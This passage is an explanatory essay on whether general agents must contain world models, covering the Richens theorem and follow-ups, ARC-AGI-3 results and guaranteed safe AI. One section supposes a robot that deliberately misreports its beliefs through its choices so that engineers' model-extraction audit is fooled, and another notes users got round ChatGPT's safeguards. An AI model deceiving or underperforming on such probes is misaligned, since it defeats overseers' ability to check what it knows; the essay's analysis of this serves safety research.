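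The proof assumes an environment much tidier than a warehouse:

- It has a finite number of states and actions, with at least two actions.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The transition probabilities never change.
- The agent observes the full state at every moment.
- The agent's policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action.

The assumption that every state is reachable rules out irreversible events. Under this assumption, a robot that breaks a glass can always return to a state in which the glass is whole.

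A basic goal requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. The depth n of a sequence of basic goals is the number of goals the agent must complete in order. A composite goal joins several sequences with "or", and the agent succeeds if it completes any of them. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to weigh the difficulty of the repair against the chance of finding an engineer.

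The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. For every composite goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent)

If the best possible robot would deal with the faulty machine 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.25 must do so at least 60% of the time. This condition concerns only the agent's competence. Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent is rational in the economist's sense, or that it was built or trained in any particular way.

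### Inferring a probability from a series of bets

The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals and inferring a probability from its choices. Suppose an engineer wants to find out what a robot knows about a warehouse door that jams on 30% of attempts to open it. She tells the robot to signal and then try the door ten times. It succeeds if it sounds its horn first and the door jams at most k times, or if it flashes its lamp first and the door jams more than k times. The robot cannot control how often the door jams, so the best it can do is bet on the likelier outcome, and its choice of signal shows which outcome it bet on.

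| k | Chance of at most k jams | Chance of more than k jams | Best opening action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Lamp |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Lamp |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Lamp |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Horn |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Horn |

The best possible robot switches from lamp to horn at k = 3. The engineer divides 3 by the ten attempts and gets an estimate of 0.3 without watching the door. In general, the robot switches at the median number of jams, which is never more than one away from the average.

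A less capable robot may switch in the wrong place. With δ = 0.5, it can bet on the less likely alternative only if that alternative is at least half as likely as the other, so it could choose either way at k = 2 and k = 3. The switch would then come at k = 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate would lie between 0.2 and 0.4.

Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state produces the whole transition function. The agent needs to be competent at only a small set of these either-or goals, not at every goal of the same depth. Richens and colleagues describe their result as the missing counterpart of two familiar procedures. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a model and a policy. Their algorithm derives a model from a policy and a set of goals.

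### How accurate the model must be

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each attempt takes up two steps of the goal, one for returning to the door and trying it and one for the outcome. The opening action adds another step, so a goal of depth 51 allows 25 attempts. For an agent that never falls short of the best possible (δ = 0) and a transition with P = 0.5, the limit on the error is

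√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.10

Higher failure rates weaken the guarantee, but greater depth can make up for them. An agent with δ = 0.9 would need to maintain that rate to a depth of 501 for the same limit to hold.

The guarantee is much weaker in relative terms for rare events. In the earlier warehouse example, a person steps into the aisle on 1 crossing in 100. At depth 51, the limit on the error for P = 0.01 is about 0.02, twice the probability. The table gives the limits for deeper goals, again with δ = 0.

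| True probability | Depth 51 (25 attempts) | Depth 501 (250 attempts) | Depth 5,001 (2,500 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

With 25 crossings and P = 0.01, the chance that nobody steps out is 78%. The robot therefore bets on "at most k people" from k = 0 onwards, and the estimate is zero. A robot that believed people never stepped out, or that one did every 40 crossings on average, would make the same bets. Reducing the error to a fifth of the true probability would require a robot that is as good as possible at goals spanning 2,500 crossings, or five days of work.

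Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a limited horizon or an imperfect record need not learn some low-probability transitions. They regard this as intuitive, since such an agent can get by with a sparse model of the common ones. This is a serious gap for safety, because meeting a person in the aisle is the event that matters most and also one of the rarest. An agent could satisfy the theorem's standard of generality and still have no useful estimate of how often that will happen.

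### Agents with immediate or single goals

The bound is uninformative at depth 1 because its denominator is zero. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about agents whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their next action. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

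An agent with immediate goals still needs to know which action is best, though this is much less information than a transition function contains. To avoid a collision in the next second, the warehouse robot has to know that stopping is safer than continuing, but not whether the risk of continuing is 2% or 20%.

The main theorem also doesn't cover an agent with a single goal, however long the goal takes to achieve, because the proof compares the agent's choices across several goals. A model-free robot trained only to cross one aisle could do this very well without containing a recoverable world model. The argument concerns agents that can take on many different tasks, the kind at issue in the debate about general intelligence.

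### Extraction in a world with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

More experienced agents yielded more accurate models. With probe goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), the rate in the theorem, where n is the greatest depth at which each group of agents kept its average failure rate to 0.04. For the most experienced agents, deeper probe goals reduced the average error from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, but it stayed at 0.031 up to depth 600,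 presumably because the agents had learned the environment no more accurately than that.

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The algorithm worked anyway, which suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice.

However, every agent in the experiment was model-based. Each had learned a table of transition probabilities and planned with it, although the extraction algorithm used only the resulting choices. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model known to be there, but not that a model-free agent would acquire one.

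Scale is another obstacle. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With 25 attempts per probe, a search that halves the range of k each time needs about five probes per transition, or 10,000 in all. A robot with a camera has far too many possible states to list. Richens and colleagues leave scalable algorithms to future work.

### The good regulator theorem and causal models

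The idea that a capable agent must model its environment is much older. The good regulator theorem, published by Conant and Ashby in 1970, is often taken to show that anything that controls a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues argue that it shows only that an agent that minimises the entropy, or disorder, of its environment must have a deterministic policy, and that even this requires several strong assumptions. Conant and Ashby then interpret the policy as a model. But a deterministic policy may prescribe the same action in every state, so by this reading a warehouse robot that always stops could count as a model of its warehouse. The 2025 theorem has a stricter standard, because the recovered model must predict what each action will do.

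Theorems about rational choice, such as Savage's, show that an agent whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if it held particular beliefs and maximised expected utility, but those beliefs can be entirely false. The 2025 theorem ties the recovered model to the real environment because it assumes that the agent actually succeeds there.

A 2024 result by Richens and Everitt is more closely related. According to the 2025 paper, it shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. The 2025 theorem is about handling new goals in an unchanged environment, which requires less knowledge.

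The difference appears when two things change at the same moment. Suppose a lamp in the aisle always comes on just as a person steps out. The lamp may signal people to cross, or people may trigger it through a motion sensor. A transition function that records only how often the two events occur together fits both explanations, and the robot can plan perfectly well with it while the warehouse stays as it is. But if an electrician disconnects the lamp, the robot needs to know which explanation is right, because people will stop stepping out if the lamp was their signal, but will keep stepping out with no lamp to warn the robot if they were triggering it. An agent can therefore satisfy the 2025 theorem and still lack knowledge it needs to stay safe after a change.

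### Random policies and hidden states

The theorem assumes that an agent chooses its actions deterministically and sees all of its surroundings, which excludes many real agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For stochastic policies, the new proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin over every either-or goal would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. The error bound is also looser. With 25 attempts and δ = 0, it rises from 0.10 to about 0.18 for P = 0.5, and from 0.02 to about 0.08 for P = 0.01.

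The extension to hidden states leads to the odd conclusion that an optimal agent must know the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. It needs them only to choose its opening action, which serves as a bet. After that, it can move at random, since it has no deadline and random movement eventually reaches every state.

Cifuentes explains that this works because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent in a world where every state looks the same would not need to know anything about that world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. These qualifications are substantial, because people usually give a robot goals that it can check with its own sensors, and they want the work done quickly.

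Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, come closer to that situation. They assume that an experimenter can reset the environment to recreate a history and probe the agent repeatedly. Under that assumption, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must implicitly encode a predictive model of how its observations change. Approximate resets add only a small, bounded error. Resets are easy to provide in a simulator but not in a working warehouse.

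Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be less general than the original theorem requires. A goal such as "at most 12 jams in 25 attempts" joins about 17 million sequences of jams and successes with "or". The new proof needs only goals with two alternatives, such as either one jam or five successes in a row. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than in the original bound.

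### Certifying one transition at a time

According to the original theorem, an agent that keeps any fixed failure rate below 1 at great enough depths must have an arbitrarily accurate model. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubt that imperfect agents can do this. Suppose an agent achieves some goal only 95% as often as the best possible agent. If it has to achieve the goal 14 times in a row, returning to its starting point each time, it will succeed less than half as often as the best agent, because 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49. With more repetitions the ratio approaches zero, so the agent can't keep any fixed failure rate below 1 at every depth.

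The proof covers only deterministic, suboptimal policies that ignore history. It also assumes that when a goal is repeated, the agent acts in each repetition exactly as it would if given the goal once, so the conclusion might not hold for an agent that remembers and corrects its mistakes.

When shortfalls compound, greater depth eventually stops improving the guarantee. Suppose each step of a goal lowers the agent's chance of success by 1% relative to the best agent, so that 1 − δ = 0.99ⁿ. The limit on the error for P = 0.5 then falls to about 0.12 at a depth of around 100 and rises beyond that. An arbitrarily accurate model is guaranteed only for agents whose shortfall does not compound in this way.

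Lu and colleagues therefore abandon guarantees about the whole environment and certify single transitions. They reason that long tasks often turn on a few bottlenecks, such as logging in to a website, and that an agent can succeed while misunderstanding much of the rest. For a chosen transition, their algorithm gives the agent a series of either-or goals, in which the transition must occur exactly r times in N attempts or exactly r + 1 times. Each choice narrows the range of probabilities consistent with a failure rate of at most δ. For a certified transition, with δ below one half, the error is at most

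1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With 25 attempts and δ = 0, this limit is 0.019 for every value of P. That is about a fifth of the original bound for P = 0.5, but almost no improvement for P = 0.01, where the original bound was 0.020. So the new method does not solve the problem of rare dangers. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, about 0.03 of the limit remains however many attempts the agent makes, and beyond a depth of about 500 the original bound is tighter.

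The algorithm also takes the true probability as an input, and certifies a transition only if that probability falls within the range implied by the agent's choices. Engineers can therefore use the certificate to check whether the agent's choices agree with a figure they already have from a simulator, logged data or direct measurement. If they do not know how often people step into the aisle, they cannot use the certificate to find out. Lu and colleagues accept this and present the procedure as a limited audit in a trusted test environment.

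In one of their tests, an agent navigated a maze of 625 cells. It consistently fetched a key and unlocked a door when the researchers placed them at certified transitions. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The test supports using the method to judge where an agent is reliable. But this agent, too, planned its route using a model it had learned from experience, so the result does not extend to agents without an explicit model.

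### What extraction yields from an agent that does not try

Richens and colleagues suggest that, for safety, engineers could extract a world model from a capable model-free agent and use it to check the agent's plans. The model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. But extraction works only if the agent does its best on the probe goals.

Suppose the robot in the door example always sounds its horn, whatever the goal, perhaps because its training never included goals of this kind. The algorithm will estimate that the door almost never jams. If the robot always flashes its lamp instead, the algorithm will estimate that the door always jams. Both look like ordinary estimates, although the robot's choices had nothing to do with the door.

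An agent may also know the dynamics but plan badly. Richens and colleagues note that their extraction algorithm can then underestimate what the agent knows, and that methods that examine a network's internal activations might succeed where theirs fails. If the agent plans well from false beliefs, the algorithm recovers those beliefs. Richens and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this case, in which the agent only has to do well according to its own model.

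Deliberate deception is harder to detect. A robot that knows the door jams 30% of the time could bet as if the figure were 60%. Its choices would be consistent, and an engineer could not distinguish them from those of a robot that believed the higher figure. The deceptive robot would do badly on the probe goals, so the theorem would no longer apply to it. But to discover this, the engineer would have to let it try the door many times and count the jams, and that count would give her the true rate without her having to infer it from the robot's choices.

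A model that explains an agent's behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what the world is like. Lu and colleagues prove in general that if an agent falls far enough short of the best possible performance on every goal in a set, one can always construct an incorrect world model in which the same behaviour looks competent.

### Is there "no model-free path"?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. For the environments and agents that the theorem covers, this follows if "model-free" means having no knowledge of the dynamics, but not if it describes only the method of training, which the theorem does not restrict. The theorem implies that an agent trained by model-free methods that became general would have acquired an implicit world model along the way.

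The theorem also leaves open how the agent uses its knowledge. Suppose a planner with a perfect model of the warehouse computes the best action for every state, every goal up to depth 51 and every stage of progress towards that goal. Someone stores the answers in a table, then deletes the planner and the model. An agent that looks up its actions in the table satisfies the theorem's conditions with δ = 0, and an engineer could reconstruct the model from its choices. Yet the agent never predicts anything or compares the consequences of two actions. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

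No one could build such a table for a realistic environment. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so any real agent has to store its knowledge far more compactly. The most efficient way to do that may well be to combine a compact description of how the environment changes with a method of planning. This efficiency argument for something closer to an explicit world model is plausible, but it is not part of the theorem.

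The theorem supports only the weakest of the three claims about necessity, that a general agent must contain knowledge of its environment's dynamics. It does not show that this knowledge needs a separate component. It also does not show that the knowledge must come from video or touch, because the proof does not refer to how the agent acquired its policy.

The theorem's standard of generality is also stricter than the everyday one. A person can cope well with unfamiliar tasks and still bet badly on how often a door will jam in 25 attempts. Such a person's failure rate on deep goals might be close to 1, so the theorem would guarantee very little about what they know.

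Richens and colleagues see their result as a reason to build explicit world models. If an agent has to learn the dynamics of its environment anyway, they argue, engineers may as well model them directly and gain the advantages in planning, data efficiency and interpretability. But the same premise can also support leaving out an explicit model, since engineers may not need a separate component if direct training on a wide range of tasks produces the necessary knowledge as a by-product.

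## The case that general intelligence does not need a separate world model

In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks and his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built robots that moved around cluttered offices without a central model of their surroundings. Brooks connected sensors to motors through several simple layers of control that all ran at once, an approach he explained in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). Most other robots of the time turned sensor readings into a model of the room and planned a route through it before moving.

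His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers. The lowest stopped the robot before a collision and moved it away from anything that approached. The second chose a new random direction about every ten seconds, so the robot wandered. The third looked for distant places and steered towards them. Each layer worked without the ones above it, so Allen could still avoid people if the third layer failed.

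Herbert, a later robot, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. Its arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed when something interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers. If a person gave Herbert a can, the hand closed on that too, although no part of the robot had predicted that a can would arrive.

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. He thought a robot does better to sense the world often than to rely on a stored model, which leaves things out and goes out of date. He rejected the objective models of traditional AI, which list every object and track it over time, but he did not reject every kind of internal record. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020) quotes his complaint that critics had read him that way.

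A robot cannot observe what has not happened yet, however often it looks. The warehouse robot can wait until it sees a person before braking, as long as it can still stop in time. If its stopping distance is longer than the distance it can see into the aisle, it needs some form of foresight, or a rule that keeps it slow near blind corners. Brooks expected that adding layers would produce higher intelligence, but nobody has built a general agent that way.

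Brooks also thought that AI research should start from mobile robots. In reply, *Intelligence without Robots* argued that operating systems and databases are also real environments, and are cheaper to experiment in. Today's coding agents work in such environments, and they often follow Brooks's advice to observe the world instead of modeling it. An agent can find out whether a program works by running it and reading any error message, without having to predict the result.

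### One network, several predictions

Unlike Brooks, who was suspicious of stored knowledge, modern proponents of this case accept that a general agent needs to know how its environment behaves, as the theorem of Richens and colleagues implies. But they deny that engineers have to build a separate component for that knowledge. In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver and three colleagues argued that an agent that learns to maximise reward in a rich enough environment will acquire perception, knowledge and planning because it needs them to succeed.

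Developers of language models add a cheaper stage before reinforcement learning. They first train one network to predict a huge variety of text, and often images, in which people describe events, actions and results. They then train it by reinforcement learning on tasks such as fixing software. The first stage supplies broad knowledge and the second strengthens whatever helps the agent act, so developers don't have to decide in advance which parts of the world to model.

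Zhu shows mathematically why one network can do both jobs. Let h be the history, g the task, a the next action and o′ the observation that follows it. The joint distribution p(o′, a | h, g) gives the probability of each combination of action and observation. By the chain rule of probability, it can be split in two ways:

p(o′, a | h, g) = π(a | h, g) × p(o′ | h, a, g)

p(o′, a | h, g) = p(o′ | h, g) × p(a | h, o′, g)

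The first line multiplies a policy by a forward model, which predicts the result of an action. The second multiplies a prediction of the future made without knowing the action by an inverse model, which infers the action that led from one observation to the next.

Suppose engineers have 100 recordings of the warehouse robot at the moment when its camera detected movement beside the rack. The figures are invented.

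| Action | Next image shows the robot stopped | Next image shows the robot further on |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 76 | 4 |
| Continue | 1 | 19 |

All four predictions come from this table:

- Policy: the robot braked in 80 of 100 recordings, so π(brake | h, g) = 0.80.
- Forward model: after braking it stopped in 76 of 80, so p(stopped | h, brake, g) = 0.95.
- Future prediction: it stopped in 77 of 100, so p(stopped | h, g) = 0.77.
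- Inverse model: of the 77 recordings in which it stopped, it had braked in 76, so p(brake | h, stopped, g) ≈ 0.99.

Either pair multiplies to 0.76, the share of recordings in which the robot braked and stopped.

A language model can learn these predictions with its usual training method, which is to predict the next item in a sequence. If engineers write each recording as a task followed by alternating observations and actions, the model learns a policy by predicting the actions and a forward model by predicting the observations. If they put the later observation before the action, the model learns to predict that observation without seeing the action, and then to infer the action from the observations before and after it.

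But a network that predicts recordings accurately can still be wrong about the results of the robot's own actions. Suppose human operators made the recordings and braked when they heard footsteps that the camera could not detect. People would then appear more often after braking, and the network would learn to predict a person whenever the robot brakes. That prediction is mistaken when the robot brakes on its own for a plastic sheet, because no footsteps prompted the braking. Zhu likewise warns that standard language training does not guarantee reliable predictions after unfamiliar interventions or over long periods. Reinforcement learning helps because the agent observes the results of actions it chose itself.

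The mathematics shows that a separate world model is unnecessary in principle, but not that agents work better without one. Chu and colleagues cite agents that learned from outcomes predicted by a world model and matched or beat model-free agents on Atari games, simulated movement tasks and Minecraft.

### World-action models

Some robotics researchers now train a single system, which Zhu calls a world-action model, to predict both the next observation and the next action. One attraction is that the system learns more from each recording than it would by predicting only actions. A robot arm's action may consist of only seven numbers, six for the position and angle of the gripper and one for opening or closing it, while the next camera image may contain hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

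A model can predict future images and actions with one mostly shared network, or with separate video and action modules that exchange information. DreamZero, for example, generates both together, using a shared network with different output parts. Its developers leave reasoning over long tasks to future work.

Another system, Fast-WAM, also learns to predict video and actions, but once trained it can produce an action without generating future frames. According to Zhu, it performed competitively with systems that generate both video and actions. The benefit of predicting the world may therefore come largely from what the network learns in training.

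Systems like these make it harder to settle the dispute over separate components. An engineer can ask a world-action model for a forecast, much as LeCun wants. But if the forecast and the action come from the same weights, the engineer cannot replace the predictor without changing the policy. And if the system chose its action without forecasting, a forecast requested afterwards may not explain the choice. Advocates of direct training and of world models can both cite such a system as support, because it can be described as a policy whose extra training signal is next-state prediction.

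### Language-model agents in unfamiliar games

The best public test of whether language-model agents can learn new dynamics is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based puzzle games. Players get no instructions and have to discover what each action does, what counts as winning and how to win. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says that the games avoid language and outside knowledge, and that people can solve all of them. The paper's April revision reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% at the benchmark's release in March 2026.

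ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, then examined 160 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The most common failure was that a model identified what an action did but could not turn this into a rule for the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by the fourth step that one action rotates a container, and by the sixth that another pours paint. It never worked out that it should rotate the container before pouring, and it scored zero.

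In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions using a wrong theory of the controls, that clicking would teleport the active character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, and Opus made no progress with the same theory. Finishing one level was poor evidence that the agent had learned how the game worked.

Six months after the release, results looked very different. The table uses scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and separate reports. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games and controls the model's memory.

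| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
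| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either, so the October and November scores should not be compared with Astra's 62.7%. On the standard harness alone, scores rose from 7.78% in July to 62.7% in September, which is still a very large gain.

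OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing the harness to retain reasoning and condense conversations tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Sol also solved all six levels of the paint game. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra, with the adapter, scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. That was 34 points above its best score on the standard harness. Better memory greatly improved the same network's results without any new component for prediction, which suggests that the agent had failed partly because it didn't remember what it had already found out.

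Such a harness could make the test too easy. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings available to every customer.

Astra also learned quickly, needing fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It is now hard to argue that language-model agents cannot learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it, at least for small games with discrete moves. Not every language model does this well, though. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89% on the first ARC-AGI test, which consists of static puzzles, but only 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3 in October.

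### Longer tasks, and what nobody outside the laboratories can check

Agents can now also complete much longer tasks. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1", published in January 2026, lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

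In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current set of tasks contains too few long ones. A 50% success rate is also far below what most employers would accept. Still, work that takes a person 16 hours involves many steps. An agent that finishes half of such tasks must either make few serious errors or repair most of them, so the compounding of errors that LeCun predicted has not stopped progress on this kind of work.

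Newer results also support this case, but they come from the developer. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model scored 5.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. On another test, which uses real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts.

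None of these results can show that general intelligence needs no separate world model, because the laboratories publish little about how they build their best systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. That is compatible with a single network trained as described above, but also with extra training on predicting the effects of actions, or with a separate simulator that supplied practice tasks. It is also unclear how much the models had practised on similar games. The scores are evidence of what these products can do, but only weak evidence about which design made it possible.

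### Robots trained to act directly

Published robot policies offer a cleaner comparison. Developers build a vision-language-action model by training a network on images and text, then on recordings of robots, until it can turn a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into movements. The first stage helps the model handle unfamiliar instructions and objects. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had not had the same initial training.

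In "π0.5" (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested a policy of this kind in homes that were absent from its training data. The company trained it on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in about 100 homes, plus a much larger mixture of data from other robots and the web. The policy first wrote a short subtask, such as picking up a plate, and then produced the movements for it, without predicting any future images. It could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in the new homes. Performance improved with the number of homes in the training data, and with about 100 it came close to that of a policy trained in the test homes. The company scored the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink earned about half the marks, and the scores don't measure how often the robot would finish the job.

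Physical Intelligence let a later policy learn from its own attempts. A value function estimated how close each attempt was to success, and training favoured the actions that improved the estimate. "A VLA That Learns From Experience" (2025) reports that the robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. The method is model-free because nothing in it predicts what the robot will see next.

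Results are better in factories than in homes, but they are also easier to obtain because a factory robot repeats the same task under steady conditions. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. At that rate, a robot that handled 1,000 parts a day would get about 40 wrong.

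LeCun objects that such results remain far below what children do. In his 2024 Harvard lecture, he said that any ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and load the dishwasher without practice, and returned to his example of the teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours. He asked why, if language models can pass the bar exam, there were still no household robots that could do those chores and no cars that could drive themselves everywhere.

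The usual reply is that a ten-year-old has had ten years of experience with plates and tables, so the fair comparison is with a network that has already learned from a vast amount of video and robot data. That experience explains some of the gap but not all of it, because the 400 hours in π0.5 covered a narrow range of chores and still left the robot less dependable than a child.

A better reply is that robots with separate world models do not clear tables on the first try either. V-JEPA 2-AC needed photographs of intermediate goals just to pick up a cup and put it down, and we cannot attribute its advantage over Octo to planning alone. So the weakness is common to current robots in general, and LeCun's explanation for it remains a hypothesis.

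Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, which shows that machines can drive well given far more practice than a teenager needs. But their software explicitly predicts how other road users will move before it chooses a path, so their success does not settle whether general intelligence needs a separate world model.

Whether a separate world model is necessary depends largely on whether general intelligence includes learning quickly. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A robot that needs thousands of hours to learn what a child learns in an afternoon does not meet that standard, however well it eventually performs.

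### Agents that write their own model

Another way to avoid designing a world model in advance is to let the agent write one as a computer program. Program synthesis is the search for a program that fits given examples. When a neural network proposes the programs and ordinary software runs and checks them, the system is called neurosymbolic because it combines learned and symbolic parts.

WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis presented in 2024, works this way. Its method can be followed on a simplified version of the paint game, with a container that can face any of the four sides of a canvas:

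1. The agent tries some actions and records what each one changed.
2. A language model writes a program that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.
3. The computer runs the program on every recorded step. If a prediction is wrong, the language model receives the error and revises the code.
4. The agent also requires the program to contain some route to the reward. If the program implies that winning is impossible, the language model has to find another explanation that fits the records.
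5. A planner searches the program for a sequence of actions that wins, and the agent tries it. Any surprise goes into the records, and the revision starts again.

Suppose the agent has poured paint only while the container faced the top. A program that always colours the top side fits everything it has seen. The agent then rotates the container once, pours, and finds that the right side has changed colour. The first program fails on the new record, and the language model replaces it with something like this:

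```
def next_state(side, canvas, action):
    if action == "rotate":
        side = clockwise(side)
    if action == "pour":
        canvas[side] = "red"
    return side, canvas
```

If the goal is a red left side and the container faces the top, the planner can work out that it should rotate three times and then pour, without making a move in the game. Opus 4.7 missed this inference. In simple grid worlds and simulated household tasks, Tang and colleagues found that WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning and could transfer its knowledge to a new environment by editing the code.

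Related methods have done well in ARC Prize's competitions. SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, trains a language model on its own searches for programs and solves up to 52% of the original ARC puzzles with open-source models, according to ARC Prize. ARC Prize (2025) calls the general pattern of proposing, checking and improving an answer a refinement loop. A prize-winning ARC-AGI-3 entry from Tufa Labs lets a 27-billion-parameter model write code during the game. ARC Prize reports that the team got worse results with hand-crafted tools than when it let the model improvise.

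Large language models may now do something similar without a special system around them. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. As far as is known, nobody gave Astra a separate world model, but in these games it wrote down something close to one. The strongest evidence for general-purpose networks is therefore also partly evidence for explicit models.

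A program like WorldCoder's is an explicit world model by any definition, since an engineer can read it, test it and replace one line. Astra's notes are a less clear case, because the network that writes the rules also has to apply them and may not do so faithfully. Either way, the agent builds the model when a task needs one, and its designers do not have to include a predictor from the start.

Code is much better suited to modeling games with a few exact rules than to modeling a kitchen. A short program can specify which side of a canvas turns red, but it would be hard to write one that predicts how a wet plate slips or where a dropped shirt will fold. Tenenbaum's probabilistic programs are one attempt to handle such cases. Someone still has to turn camera images into the objects the program refers to, and if that step misses a glass at the edge of the table, even correct code will produce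 a wrong forecast.

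## The case for building world models so that safety can be proved

Even if a general agent works without a separate world model, the engineers responsible for it may want one, so that they can check its actions before it takes them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make this case for a family of methods that they call guaranteed safe AI. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Joshua Tenenbaum. Their proposal has three components:

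- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. It produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

The world model can be separate from the agent, which may be a language model, a model-free policy or anything else. The guarantee can hold even if nobody understands how the agent works, so the proposal does not depend on whether intelligence requires a world model. The world model can be incomplete as long as it covers the effects that matter to the specification, and it should preferably overestimate the dangerous ones.

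Without a world model, engineers can prove only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. They might prove that a warehouse robot's controller never commands a speed above 1 metre per second, but whether that speed injures anyone depends on the warehouse. Testing can show real outcomes, but only in the situations tested. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

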